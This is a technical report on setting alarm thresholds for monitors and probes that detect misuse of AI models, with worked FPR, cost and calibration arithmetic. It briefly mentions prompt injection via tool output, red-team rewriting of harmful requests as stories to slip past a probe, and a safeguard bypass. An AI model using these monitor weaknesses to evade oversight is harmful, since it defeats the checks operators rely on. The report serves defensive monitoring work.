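FPRs below 0.05% make up one two-thousandth of the range that AUROC covers. Two monitors can therefore have AUROCs that differ by less than 0.0005 even if one catches 90% of misuse before it raises any false alarms, while the other catches nothing until its FPR reaches 0.05% and then matches the first. An operator who can accept an FPR of only 0.04% would catch at least 90% of misuse with the first monitor and none with the second.

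*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for its probes across six test datasets. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to act as a classifier, caught about 55%.

At a 1% FPR, 10 million benign exchanges a day would produce 100,000 false flags, 20 times as many as in the earlier example. The researchers' test sets contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the probe's precision on them would be about 98%, compared with about 4% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. High-stakes conversations include ordinary requests for medical advice and are probably much more common than misuse, so 4% may be too pessimistic for detecting them. But the researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language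 models they tested could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They recommend using the probes as a first filter.

Partial measures help only if they cover the FPR at which the monitor will run. The partial AUROC that Alfano and colleagues report extends to 10% FPR, 200 times the 0.05% in the example, and even the log-space AUROC that He and colleagues use stops at 0.1%. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of the ROC curves, at a false alarm rate of 0.01% for the better intrusion detectors, because the region of interest would have been too small to see on a full-size axis.

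Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap on data from the high-stakes study. A probe with an AUROC of 0.945 caught half the high-stakes inputs at a threshold where it flagged 0.99% of the others. Gao also tested whether a probe could predict that an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. It raised no false alarms either, so the misses partly reflect a threshold that was stricter than necessary, which Gao had chosen using only 100 benign cases.

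A monitor can improve at low FPRs while its AUROC falls. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to predict refusals, optimizing it for FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% FPR limit, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. At the threshold for a 5% limit, however, recall dropped from 72% to 57%, so an operator still has to check recall at the intended threshold.

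### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

All the rates in the worked example count exchanges. A person who uses the service every day cares more about whether the monitor will interrupt them at all. If each benign exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a session of 20 exchanges has about a 1% chance of at least one. For a user with 1,000 exchanges, the chance is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

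Without independence, the calculation gives only a range. As Gao points out, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ opportunities is at least the chance for a single opportunity, which is the case when either all of them produce false alarms or none do, and at most $n$ times that chance. For this user, the range is 0.05% to 50%. More data on single exchanges won't narrow it, because such data doesn't show how false flags cluster within accounts.

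Alfano and colleagues choose their thresholds by session because a single false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work by an AI agent. They adjust the thresholds until no more than 1% or 5% of benign sessions contain any flag. Published figures do not all use the same unit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a share of queries, while Anthropic's later figures for Claude Fable 5 are for sessions.

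The base rate also depends on whether one counts messages or users. OpenAI found signs of possible psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but in 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week. For misuse, the rate could be higher per exchange than per account, because one person trying hundreds of jailbreaks adds hundreds of harmful exchanges but only one harmful account.

Recall also overstates how well a monitor stops attackers who keep trying. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. An operator can limit the number of tries by suspending accounts, but suspending everyone after a single flag would be unreasonable if 39% of heavy users will get one by mistake.

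### Requiring repeated flags

Requiring several flags before suspending an account makes mistaken suspensions much rarer. The same benign user with 1,000 exchanges has about a 1.4% chance of three or more false flags, if the flags are independent.

Take a million accounts with 1,000 exchanges each, and suppose that 100 of them belong to people who each send 20 harmful requests. The monitor again has 90% recall and an FPR of 0.05%. All 100 misusers are almost certain to reach any of the limits below:

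| Flags needed for suspension | Benign accounts suspended | Suspensions that are correct | Misusers who get a request past the monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393,500 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 2 | 90,200 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 3 | 14,400 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 1,740 | 5% | 34% |
| 5 | 170 | 37% | 41% |
| 6 | 14 | 88% | 47% |

Three flags are still far too few in this example, because suspending accounts at that point would wrongly affect 1.4% of a million accounts, or about 14,000 people. Requiring six flags reduces wrongful suspensions to 14. But by the time an account reaches six flags, there is a 47% chance that its owner has already got at least one harmful request past the monitor (last column). Someone who needs only one harmful answer may never accumulate enough flags, so repeated flags are suited to persistent misuse. The operator still has to decide separately what to do about each flagged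 request.

Security researchers have considered similar rules. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that so few users are hackers that a flagged user may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Responding to every signal is then expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

The reassuring numbers in the table depend on false flags being independent, which is unlikely in practice. A security tester may spend all day sending legitimate requests that resemble attacks. A company's software may send the same wrongly flagged template thousands of times. Within a conversation, a passage that caused one false flag can raise the scores of later exchanges.

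Suppose the average FPR is still 0.05%, but all the false flags fall on 1% of the accounts. Each of those 10,000 accounts has an FPR of 5% and averages about 50 false flags in 1,000 exchanges. Fewer benign users have any flag at all (10,000 instead of 393,500), but nearly all of the 10,000 will reach six flags. The rule therefore suspends 10,000 benign accounts instead of 14, and only 1% of its suspensions are correct. With a limit of 20 flags, the rule would still suspend almost all of these benign accounts, but it would usually miss a misuser who sends 20 harmful requests.

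Gao's test on AI agents contains a small example of such clustering. A text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. Its FPR was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern would not be visible from the overall FPR alone.

Counting at most one flag per conversation, or one per distinct prompt, removes some of the dependence between flags. It does not help the security tester, who starts a new conversation for every job. Before suspending anyone, an operator can check for remaining dependence by running the monitor in shadow deployment and counting flags per account. If flags were independent, about 14 in a million benign accounts with 1,000 exchanges each would have six or more. If thousands do, either misuse is much more common than the operator assumed or the monitor is repeatedly flagging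 the same legitimate users. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged accounts' conversations to find out which.

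## Weighing missed misuse against blocked users

An operator choosing a threshold needs to know how many benign users it would interrupt, and to decide how many interruptions to accept in order to stop one more harmful exchange. One way to set the threshold is to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake and minimise the total. Another is to cap the false positive rate and catch as much misuse as the cap allows. In its Gemini experiments, Google used a third method, choosing thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. All three methods pick a point on the same ROC curve, and each implies some number of false alarms the operator will accept to prevent one more miss, even if the operator never states it.

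### Minimising expected cost

Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of flagging a benign exchange and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose an exchange has probability $q$ of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-q)\,c_{FP}$. The expected cost of letting it pass is $q\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when $(1-q)\,c_{FP} < q\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

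$$q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general version of this rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, and the operator should flag an exchange that has only a 0.01% chance of being harmful. In Elkan's example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

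The loss from missed misuse or a blocked user is the difference in outcome between the wrong decision and the right one. An operator who counts an attack's harm as a loss when the monitor misses it and also as a gain when the monitor stops it is counting the harm twice, and will set the threshold about half as high as it should be. Elkan found a similar error in the costs published with a set of German loan applications, which included a cost for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

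Bayes' rule separates the probability $q$ into the base rate $π$ and the evidence from the score $s$. The rule for flagging then becomes

$$\frac{P(s\mid \text{harmful})}{P(s\mid \text{benign})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this score is among harmful exchanges than among benign ones. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the first factor on the right is about 100,000. If a miss and a false flag were equally bad, the operator should flag only scores that are at least 100,000 times more common among harmful exchanges. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, a ratio of 10 is enough.

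The threshold of 1 in 10,001 applies to the probability that an exchange on live traffic is harmful, which can differ greatly from the probe's score. Suppose the operator trained the probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign exchanges, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. A likelihood ratio of 10 then corresponds to a score of 10/11, or about 0.91, but a live exchange with that score has only about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Elkan proved a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. It holds only if harmful exchanges look the same in training as on live traffic, and benign ones do too.

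Real probe scores are often not accurate probabilities for any mixture. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, notes that the cost formula needs calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes an alternative that adds up the costs at every candidate threshold on a labelled validation set and picks the threshold with the lowest total.

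The invented monitor from the start of the report has recalls of 95%, 80% and 60% at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with FPRs of 20%, 5% and 1%. The table gives the cheapest choice according to how many false positives one miss is worth:

| Cheapest choice | If 1 exchange in 10 is harmful | If 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | under 0.15 | under 1,700 |
| τ = 0.8 | 0.15 to 1.8 | 1,700 to 20,000 |
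| τ = 0.5 | 1.8 to 9 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| τ = 0.2 | over 9 | over 100,000 |

For example, suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more of them but wrongly flags 400,000 more benign ones. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if stopping one harmful exchange justifies 20,000 false flags.

### A fixed budget for false positives

The second rule comes from the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, who developed it for hypothesis tests in 1928 and 1933. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the convention that grew out of their work: researchers consider only tests whose chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is below a set level, usually 5%, and among those prefer tests that make few errors of the other kind. For a monitor with recall $r$ and FPR $f$, the rule is

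$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to } f \le \alpha$$

The solution is the lowest threshold that stays within the budget $α$.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the cost rule requires known costs, whereas the Neyman-Pearson rule needs only a cap on false positives. The Neyman-Pearson rule also doesn't need the base rate, and neither does the version in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which sets two thresholds and makes no decision on cases between them.

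An operator can set the false positive rate (FPR) budget according to how much interruption users will tolerate. The conventional 5% would allow half a million false flags on a service with 10 million benign exchanges a day. The budget has to hold on live traffic, but the operator can only estimate the FPR from a sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that a classifier whose observed FPR is within the limit may well have a much higher true FPR.

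A false-positive budget implies how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, even if the operator never states it. With a budget of 5%, the invented monitor runs at τ = 0.5 whatever the base rate. According to the table, that threshold is best if one miss is as bad as 1.8 to 9 false positives when misuse is common, or 20,000 to 100,000 when it is rare. An operator who finds one of those valuations absurd should not use the same budget in both cases.

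The two rules also respond differently to a wave of attacks. If misuse becomes ten times as common, the cost rule requires only a tenth as much evidence for a flag, while the budget leaves the threshold unchanged. A budget is therefore slow to respond, but a bad estimate of the base rate cannot cause a sudden surge in refusals.

### Weighted error rates

The third rule minimises

$$w_{FP}\,f + w_{FN}\,(1-r)$$

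for weights chosen by the operator. It is closely related to the cost rule. *THORS* (2018), a paper on making classifiers sensitive to costs, writes the expected cost in terms of the two error rates and each class's share of the data. In this report's notation, the expected cost per exchange is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,f + \pi\,c_{FN}\,(1-r)$$

The two rules therefore agree when $w_{FP} = (1-π)\,c_{FP}$ and $w_{FN} = π\,c_{FN}$. Dividing one by the other gives the costs that a pair of weights implies:

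$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{w_{FN}}{w_{FP}}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Because the weights include the base rate, they are easy to misread.

Kramár and colleagues used weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. Hard negatives are benign requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Writing $m$ for the share of attacks missed, the quantity to minimise is

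$$\frac{50\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,m + 2\,f_{\text{hard}}}{57}$$

The paper's formula adds up errors dataset by dataset, but its reported results can be reproduced only by averaging the errors within each category first. The rolling-attention probe that the researchers selected has average test errors of 0.97% on ordinary traffic, 16.5% on attacks and 9.1% on hard negatives. Using these averages, the formula above gives 2.6%, close to the paper's 2.64%. Missed attacks make up more than half of this total despite their low weight, because the probe misses attacks much more often than it flags ordinary prompts.

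The researchers almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but they accept occasionally flagging a hard negative. They write that "true negatives are very rare" but presumably mean attacks, since nearly all traffic is benign.

Google's weights of 50 for false positives and 5 for misses apply to rates with very different denominators, so they don't mean that one false positive is ten times as bad as one miss. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, raising the FPR by 0.1 percentage points adds 10,000 false flags. Under Google's weights, that is as bad as missing another 1% of the harmful exchanges, which is one exchange. One miss is therefore about as bad as 10,000 false positives at this base rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, it would be about as bad as 100. Kramár and colleagues give no base rate for Gemini's traffic, so we can't work out from their weights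 how many false positives they would consider as bad as one miss.

The weight of 2 for hard negatives is just as easy to misread. If hard negatives made up about 4% of benign traffic, the weight would imply that wrongly flagging any benign request is equally harmful. If they made up only 0.1%, it would imply that wrongly flagging a security researcher is about 40 times as harmful as wrongly flagging an ordinary user.

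The weight of 2 seems to have had no effect on the threshold. The researchers chose $τ$ on validation data, and their list of datasets has hard negatives in the test data but not in the validation data. A separate list of dataset sizes contradicts the first by including long prompts and jailbreaks in the validation data, but it has no hard negatives there either. Only the 10:1 ratio between ordinary false positives and misses could influence $τ$. The weight of 2 affected the test error used to compare probes.

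This matters for security professionals because the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, but 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of multi-turn ones. Adding hard negatives to the validation data would have either raised the threshold or left it unchanged, because any extra false flags on them would have counted against a lower threshold.

### How much the weights matter

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. They found that this produced few false positives but extremely high miss rates, so they changed it once. The results for the selected probe design show what the change did:

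| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts, flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts, flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives, flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives, flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks, missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks, missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 7.67% | 2.41% |
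| Automated red teaming, missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

In the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories to get them past the monitor.

With 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the new weights would add about 49,000 false flags. If the harmful exchanges resembled the short attacks, the probe would catch eight more of them, with about 6,000 added false flags for each. If they resembled the red-team attacks, it would catch 27 more, with about 1,800 for each. The average over all five kinds of attack is about 4,000. At this base rate, the old weights treated one miss as equal to about 2,000 false flags, and the new weights treat it as equal to 10,000. On average, then, the change is worthwhile under the new weights but not under the old ones.

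The comparison may not isolate the effect of the threshold. The weights also influence which of a design's 100 random seeds does best on validation data, and the researchers do not say whether they selected the seed again. For another design, a 20-head rolling-attention probe whose scores are combined by the MultiMax rule, switching from the old weights to the new ones lowered the share of long benign prompts flagged from 19.33% to 6.53% but raised the share of short ones. Moving one probe's threshold cannot raise one of these rates and lower the other, so something besides the threshold must have changed for that design.

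The team also tried hard limits on the false positive rate, as in the Neyman–Pearson rule, but found the results confusing because they changed abruptly. A probe just under the limit can pass while a nearly identical one just over it fails, which makes hard limits awkward for comparing designs.

An early automated search over probe designs used another measure. It multiplied the FPR on ordinary prompts by 200 and the miss rates by 4, with intermediate weights for other false positives, and took the largest result instead of the sum. An FPR of 0.1% on ordinary prompts therefore counts the same as a miss rate of 5%. While a false-positive term is the largest, reducing misses doesn't improve the score, no matter how many attacks it would stop.

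### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it requires a figure for how bad a miss is relative to a false positive. For the worst harms, there is no agreed figure, and the formula can't supply one. Suppose experts judge a miss to be as bad as anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 false positives. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the required likelihood ratio then ranges from 100 down to 0.1. At 100, the monitor flags only exchanges with fairly strong evidence of harm, while at 0.1 it flags even those whose scores are ten times more common among benign exchanges than among harmful ones.

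When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That reasoning justifies a low threshold, but without some limit on the harm assigned to a miss, it would also justify blocking every query on every topic.

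The damage from a miss also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere and on how other people react. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little new. Anthropic still suspended the model for all users until July 1 because it could not verify their nationalities. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign coding requests.

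Operators can respond with a fixed budget, which at least forces them to state how many people they are prepared to interrupt. Those who worry more about misses can instead require, say, 95% recall on the most dangerous requests and choose the highest threshold that achieves it. For the invented monitor, that means flagging 20% of benign exchanges. The 95% figure also holds only for attacks like those in the test set, and real attackers will look for others.

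The right limit may also depend on how many flags reviewers can read. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those that compete for a fixed number of places. If reviewers can read 500 exchanges a day, the operator can send them the 500 with the highest scores without estimating the harm of a miss. For independent decisions where the harm from errors is uncertain, the paper lists measures that average over many thresholds, including the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities). The ordinary Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so it is a poor guide for a monitor that should act at a probability of 1 in 10,000.

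### Unequal harms and unequal burdens

Even if the average harm from a miss were known, a single threshold would ignore the differences between misses. These differences can matter a lot, as in Elkan's credit card example. When the bank approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and gains 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. When it refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, because the customer is annoyed. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%.

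A request to a language model doesn't come with a measure of how much harm it could cause. A probe trained to separate harmful from benign exchanges may score an obvious but trivial request higher than a subtle request about a dangerous pathogen. The usual remedy is a separate monitor, with its own threshold, for each kind of harm. At launch, Anthropic's monitors for Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

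Severity still varies within each topic. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. These ratings can help a company decide which weakness to fix first, but they apply to jailbreaks that have already been found. A monitor would need an estimate of severity for every incoming request.

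False positives also burden some users more than others. When Anthropic blocked most biology queries, biologists lost the use of its best public model, people in other fields gained earlier access to it, and the public gained some protection. Adding up the harms gives the same total whether 10,000 mistaken refusals fall on 10,000 people or on 100 biologists, though the biologists may be unable to do their jobs. The average at launch, when safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, also did not show how uneven the burden was.

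An operator can set a separate FPR budget for each group, for example 0.1% for ordinary traffic and 2% for security questions. A single threshold must then meet the stricter of the two budgets, which may reduce recall considerably. Treating known users differently is often better. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards. For its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic also uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to block fewer legitimate requests.

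The likelihood-ratio rule supports setting a higher threshold for verified users. If misuse is ten times rarer among them, the operator should require a likelihood ratio about ten times as high before flagging them. The argument weakens if attackers can obtain verified accounts, because misuse in that group would then be more common.

Improving the classifier can also help users affected by false positives without weakening protection. Anthropic reports that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules that define permitted biology and retrained the classifier on new data, so the reduction does not show that it now gives less weight to preventing misuse.

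### Making mistakes cheaper

The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag leads to, so an operator can reduce it by choosing a milder action. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls "a far better experience than an outright refusal". But unlike a refusal, the weaker model's answer may still give a misuser some help.

Suppose an action costs a benign user $c$ and prevents harm worth $b$ if the exchange is harmful. It is better than doing nothing when $q > c/(c+b)$. If several actions are available, the operator should compare each with the next mildest. The table uses invented costs, measured in mistaken refusals:

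| Action | Cost if benign | Harm prevented if harmful | Best when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1 in 90,000 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 0.1 | 9,000 | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| Refuse | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 to 9% |
| Suspend the account | 1,000 | 20,000 | above 9% |

If refusal were the only option, the operator should refuse when the probability of misuse exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If fallback is also available, refusal is justified only above 1 in 1,100, because fallback prevents most of the harm and burdens benign users a tenth as much. Suspension also prevents future misuse, but it needs much stronger evidence.

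A milder action also justifies a lower threshold, which can cancel the benefit to users. In the table, fallback is worthwhile at a probability of harm barely above the base rate of 1 in 100,000, so it could affect a large share of traffic. If an operator replaces refusal with an action one tenth as annoying but takes it twenty times as often, benign users are worse off overall. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, described Fable 5's safeguards at launch as "a little too trigger-happy", even though flagged users still got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8.

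## Setting the threshold on calibration data

Suppose an operator decides that a monitor may flag at most 0.05% of benign exchanges, or one in 2,000. To find a threshold that meets this limit, the operator scores a sample of benign traffic, called the calibration set, and picks a threshold that at most 0.05% of the sample exceeds. In a calibration set of 10,000 exchanges, the threshold therefore depends on only about the five highest-scoring exchanges.

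### The procedure

1. Collect benign exchanges from the service that the monitor will guard, leaving out any that helped to train the probe. If the budget applies to sessions, collect whole sessions.
2. Score them with the finished probe, combining token scores exactly as on live traffic, and sort the results from highest to lowest.
3. Take the quantile that matches the budget. With 200,000 exchanges and a budget of 0.05%, the monitor may flag 100, so the threshold is the 101st highest score and the monitor flags anything strictly above it.
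4. Measure recall at this threshold on attacks that played no part in training the probe or choosing the threshold.
5. Run the monitor in shadow deployment, where it scores live traffic but does not act, and compare its flag rate with the expected one.
6. Let the monitor act.

A new version of the probe or the monitored model changes the scores, so the operator has to start again from step 2.

Alfano and colleagues calibrated their probe on 3,846 benign sessions. The probe has one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's work, because benign scores differ between the two. A limit on the share of benign sessions flagged cannot determine both thresholds, so the researchers first found the threshold for each role that flagged 1% of its benign chunks. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 1% of benign sessions, or 38.

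At the same setting, an external classifier made from the language model Kimi K3 flagged only 23 sessions. Because it scores sessions in whole numbers from 0 to 100, many of them tie, and lowering the threshold by one point can flag enough additional sessions to exceed the budget.

Estimating recall takes less data than estimating a very low FPR. If a monitor catches 90% of 200 independent attacks, the standard error of its recall is about two percentage points. Keeping the attacks separate from the training data is harder, because one person's jailbreaks tend to resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested their probe only on attacks from people who had contributed nothing to the training data.

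### How much data the tail needs

If the true FPR is 0.05%, 10,000 benign exchanges produce five alarms on average. But an operator who sees exactly five can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.016% and 0.117% (a 95% interval), and the upper end is more than twice the 0.05% budget.

The number of alarms varies by roughly its own square root, so with $n$ independent exchanges and a true FPR of $f$, the relative standard error is

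$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nf}}$$

A standard error of 10% takes 100 alarms. At an FPR of 0.05%, that means 200,000 benign exchanges.

A monitor that raises no alarms on benign data may still have an FPR above zero. With an FPR of 0.05%, it has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 6,000 benign exchanges, so a clean result on 6,000 shows only, with about 95% confidence, that the FPR is below 0.05%. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, an external classifier made from GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions. Their usual method of estimating error, which repeatedly resamples the results, gave a standard error of zero because no resample could contain an alarm. They note that this does not mean zero risk and give an upper limit of 0.12%.

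An operator who wants to be confident of staying within the budget has to set the threshold higher than the simple quantile. Gao uses a standard result for this. If the $m$ calibration scores are independent draws from the same distribution as live benign scores, and the threshold is the $r$-th highest of them, then the true FPR follows a known distribution:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(r,\ m-r+1)$$

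This is exact when scores never tie, and errs on the side of caution when they do. Gao picks the lowest threshold for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the budget. For a budget of 0.05%, the rule works out as follows:

| Independent benign exchanges | Alarms expected at 0.05% | Relative standard error | Alarms the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 | 58% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 45% | 1 |
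| 50,000 | 25 | 20% | 16 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 10% | 83 |

If the operator accepts an FPR of 0.05%, a threshold that leaves five false alarms in 10,000 calibration exchanges has a 62% chance of exceeding that budget on live traffic. Gao's rule allows only one false alarm, an observed FPR of 0.01%. With 200,000 exchanges, the rule allows an observed FPR of 0.042%.

A small calibration set therefore lowers recall. On the high-stakes conversations, Gao had only 69 benign inputs for calibration. With so few, the rule sets the threshold at the highest of their scores to meet a 5% budget, although the expected FPR there is 1.4%. The activation probe caught half of the high-stakes test inputs at that threshold. At the threshold for a 10% budget, it caught 65% and flagged 1.99% of the benign test inputs. More calibration data would have let Gao find a threshold like this one and use it under the 5%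 budget.

The rule gives no threshold for a 5% budget when there are fewer than 59 independent benign cases. Gao had only 23 in a test on agents that operate a web application, and so set no threshold, even though the monitor's score had an AUROC of 0.87. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise false alarms, so Gao did not count their absence as a success.

### Repeated users and near-duplicates

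All these calculations assume that each exchange is separate evidence, but false alarms tend to cluster by user. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where each user contributes $k$ exchanges and $ρ$ is the correlation between false alarms from the same user. If 500 users contribute 20 exchanges each and $ρ$ is 0.2, the 10,000 exchanges are worth about 2,100 independent ones. This is enough to expect one alarm at an FPR of 0.05%.

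Alfano and colleagues accounted for the dependence between related conversations by resampling whole groups of them. Their 6,282 test sessions formed 3,619 groups. At the looser setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, with a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.39 points if the sessions had been independent. The difference was larger for sessions supplied by the security company Gray Swan. The reported rates imply that the probe flagged 11 of 57 benign sessions in that set, or 19.3%, with a standard error of 8.6 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 21 independent sessions.

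These standard errors treat the threshold as fixed, although the researchers also chose it from a sample. Even if all the calibration sessions were independent, sampling error in the threshold would add about 0.35 percentage points, bringing the total standard error to about 0.63. The gap between the 5% target and the observed 5.44% could easily be due to chance.

Exact duplicates can cause a more visible problem. If ten copies of one company's template have the ten highest scores among 10,000 exchanges, a monitor with a budget of five alarms cannot flag any of them, because it would have to flag all ten, so a single prompt sets the threshold for everyone. Deleting the copies does not fully solve this, since the company sends the template ten times and would be interrupted ten times. It is better to keep the copies when counting interruptions but treat them as one observation when estimating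 the error.

Exchanges from the same period can also be related, so even a million from one afternoon may not represent traffic at other times. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies tests for groups of accounts that jointly copy a model. Thresholds set on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against a target of 1%. Resampling individual accounts did not give reliable thresholds, because it broke up the clusters and trends that the tests react to. Resampling whole weeks worked for one of the tests, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. These tests judge a week's traffic at once, so the 12% does not predict the false alarm rate of a probe that scores single exchanges.

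### Harmful exchanges in the benign set

The operator assumes that the 200,000 calibration exchanges are benign without reading them all, so some may be harmful. If the probe works, it will give these exchanges high scores, and the operator will count them as false positives when setting the threshold. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the set contains about 20 harmful exchanges. If 18 of them are among the 100 that the monitor flags, only 82 flags are false and the true FPR is 0.041% rather than 0.05%.

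The effect is severe when misuse is more common. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 200 harmful exchanges, but only 100 exchanges are flagged. Even a probe that ranked them perfectly would miss 100 harmful exchanges, though it would have no false alarms. The operator has unintentionally capped the flag rate instead of the FPR, so recall cannot exceed 50%.

The operator only needs to label the highest-scoring exchanges. A reviewer can start at the top score and work down until they have found 100 benign ones. If the probe has 90% recall at that point, this means reading about 280 exchanges rather than 200,000.

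Removing too many exchanges causes the opposite error. Suppose the reviewer mistakes 50 benign security or biology questions for misuse and discards them. If the threshold is then set so that 100 of the remaining exchanges score above it, 150 benign exchanges actually do, and the true FPR is 0.075%. Cleaning the data with another classifier carries the same risk if it flags the same questions.

Leaving out ambiguous cases also makes the FPR look lower. The language model that labelled Alfano and colleagues' data left a chunk unlabelled if its answers to a set of policy questions did not settle whether the chunk was harmful. The evaluation excludes these chunks, so an alarm on one presumably does not count as a false positive, though on a live service it would still interrupt someone.

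### Finite-sample guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that choose thresholds with a guarantee for samples of any size, whatever the distribution of scores. For a budget $α$ and $n$ benign scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of AI agents that scout a network together. It applies this rule to 299 benign streams of web requests with a 1% budget, which sets the threshold at the 297th-lowest score, the third highest. A new benign stream then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

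That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. For any one set, the Beta distribution above gives a 42% chance that the true FPR is over 1%. To be 95% confident of staying within the budget, they would have had to set the threshold at the highest of the 299 scores. For a budget of 0.05%, the conformal rule needs at least 1,999 benign exchanges to set a threshold, and 95% confidence requires at least 5,990.

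The conformal rule is not excessively strict either. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives bounds on both sides, which for a monitor whose scores do not tie become

$$\alpha - \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \text{average FPR} \;\le\; \alpha$$

With 10,000 exchanges and a budget of 0.05%, the average FPR is between 0.04% and 0.05%.

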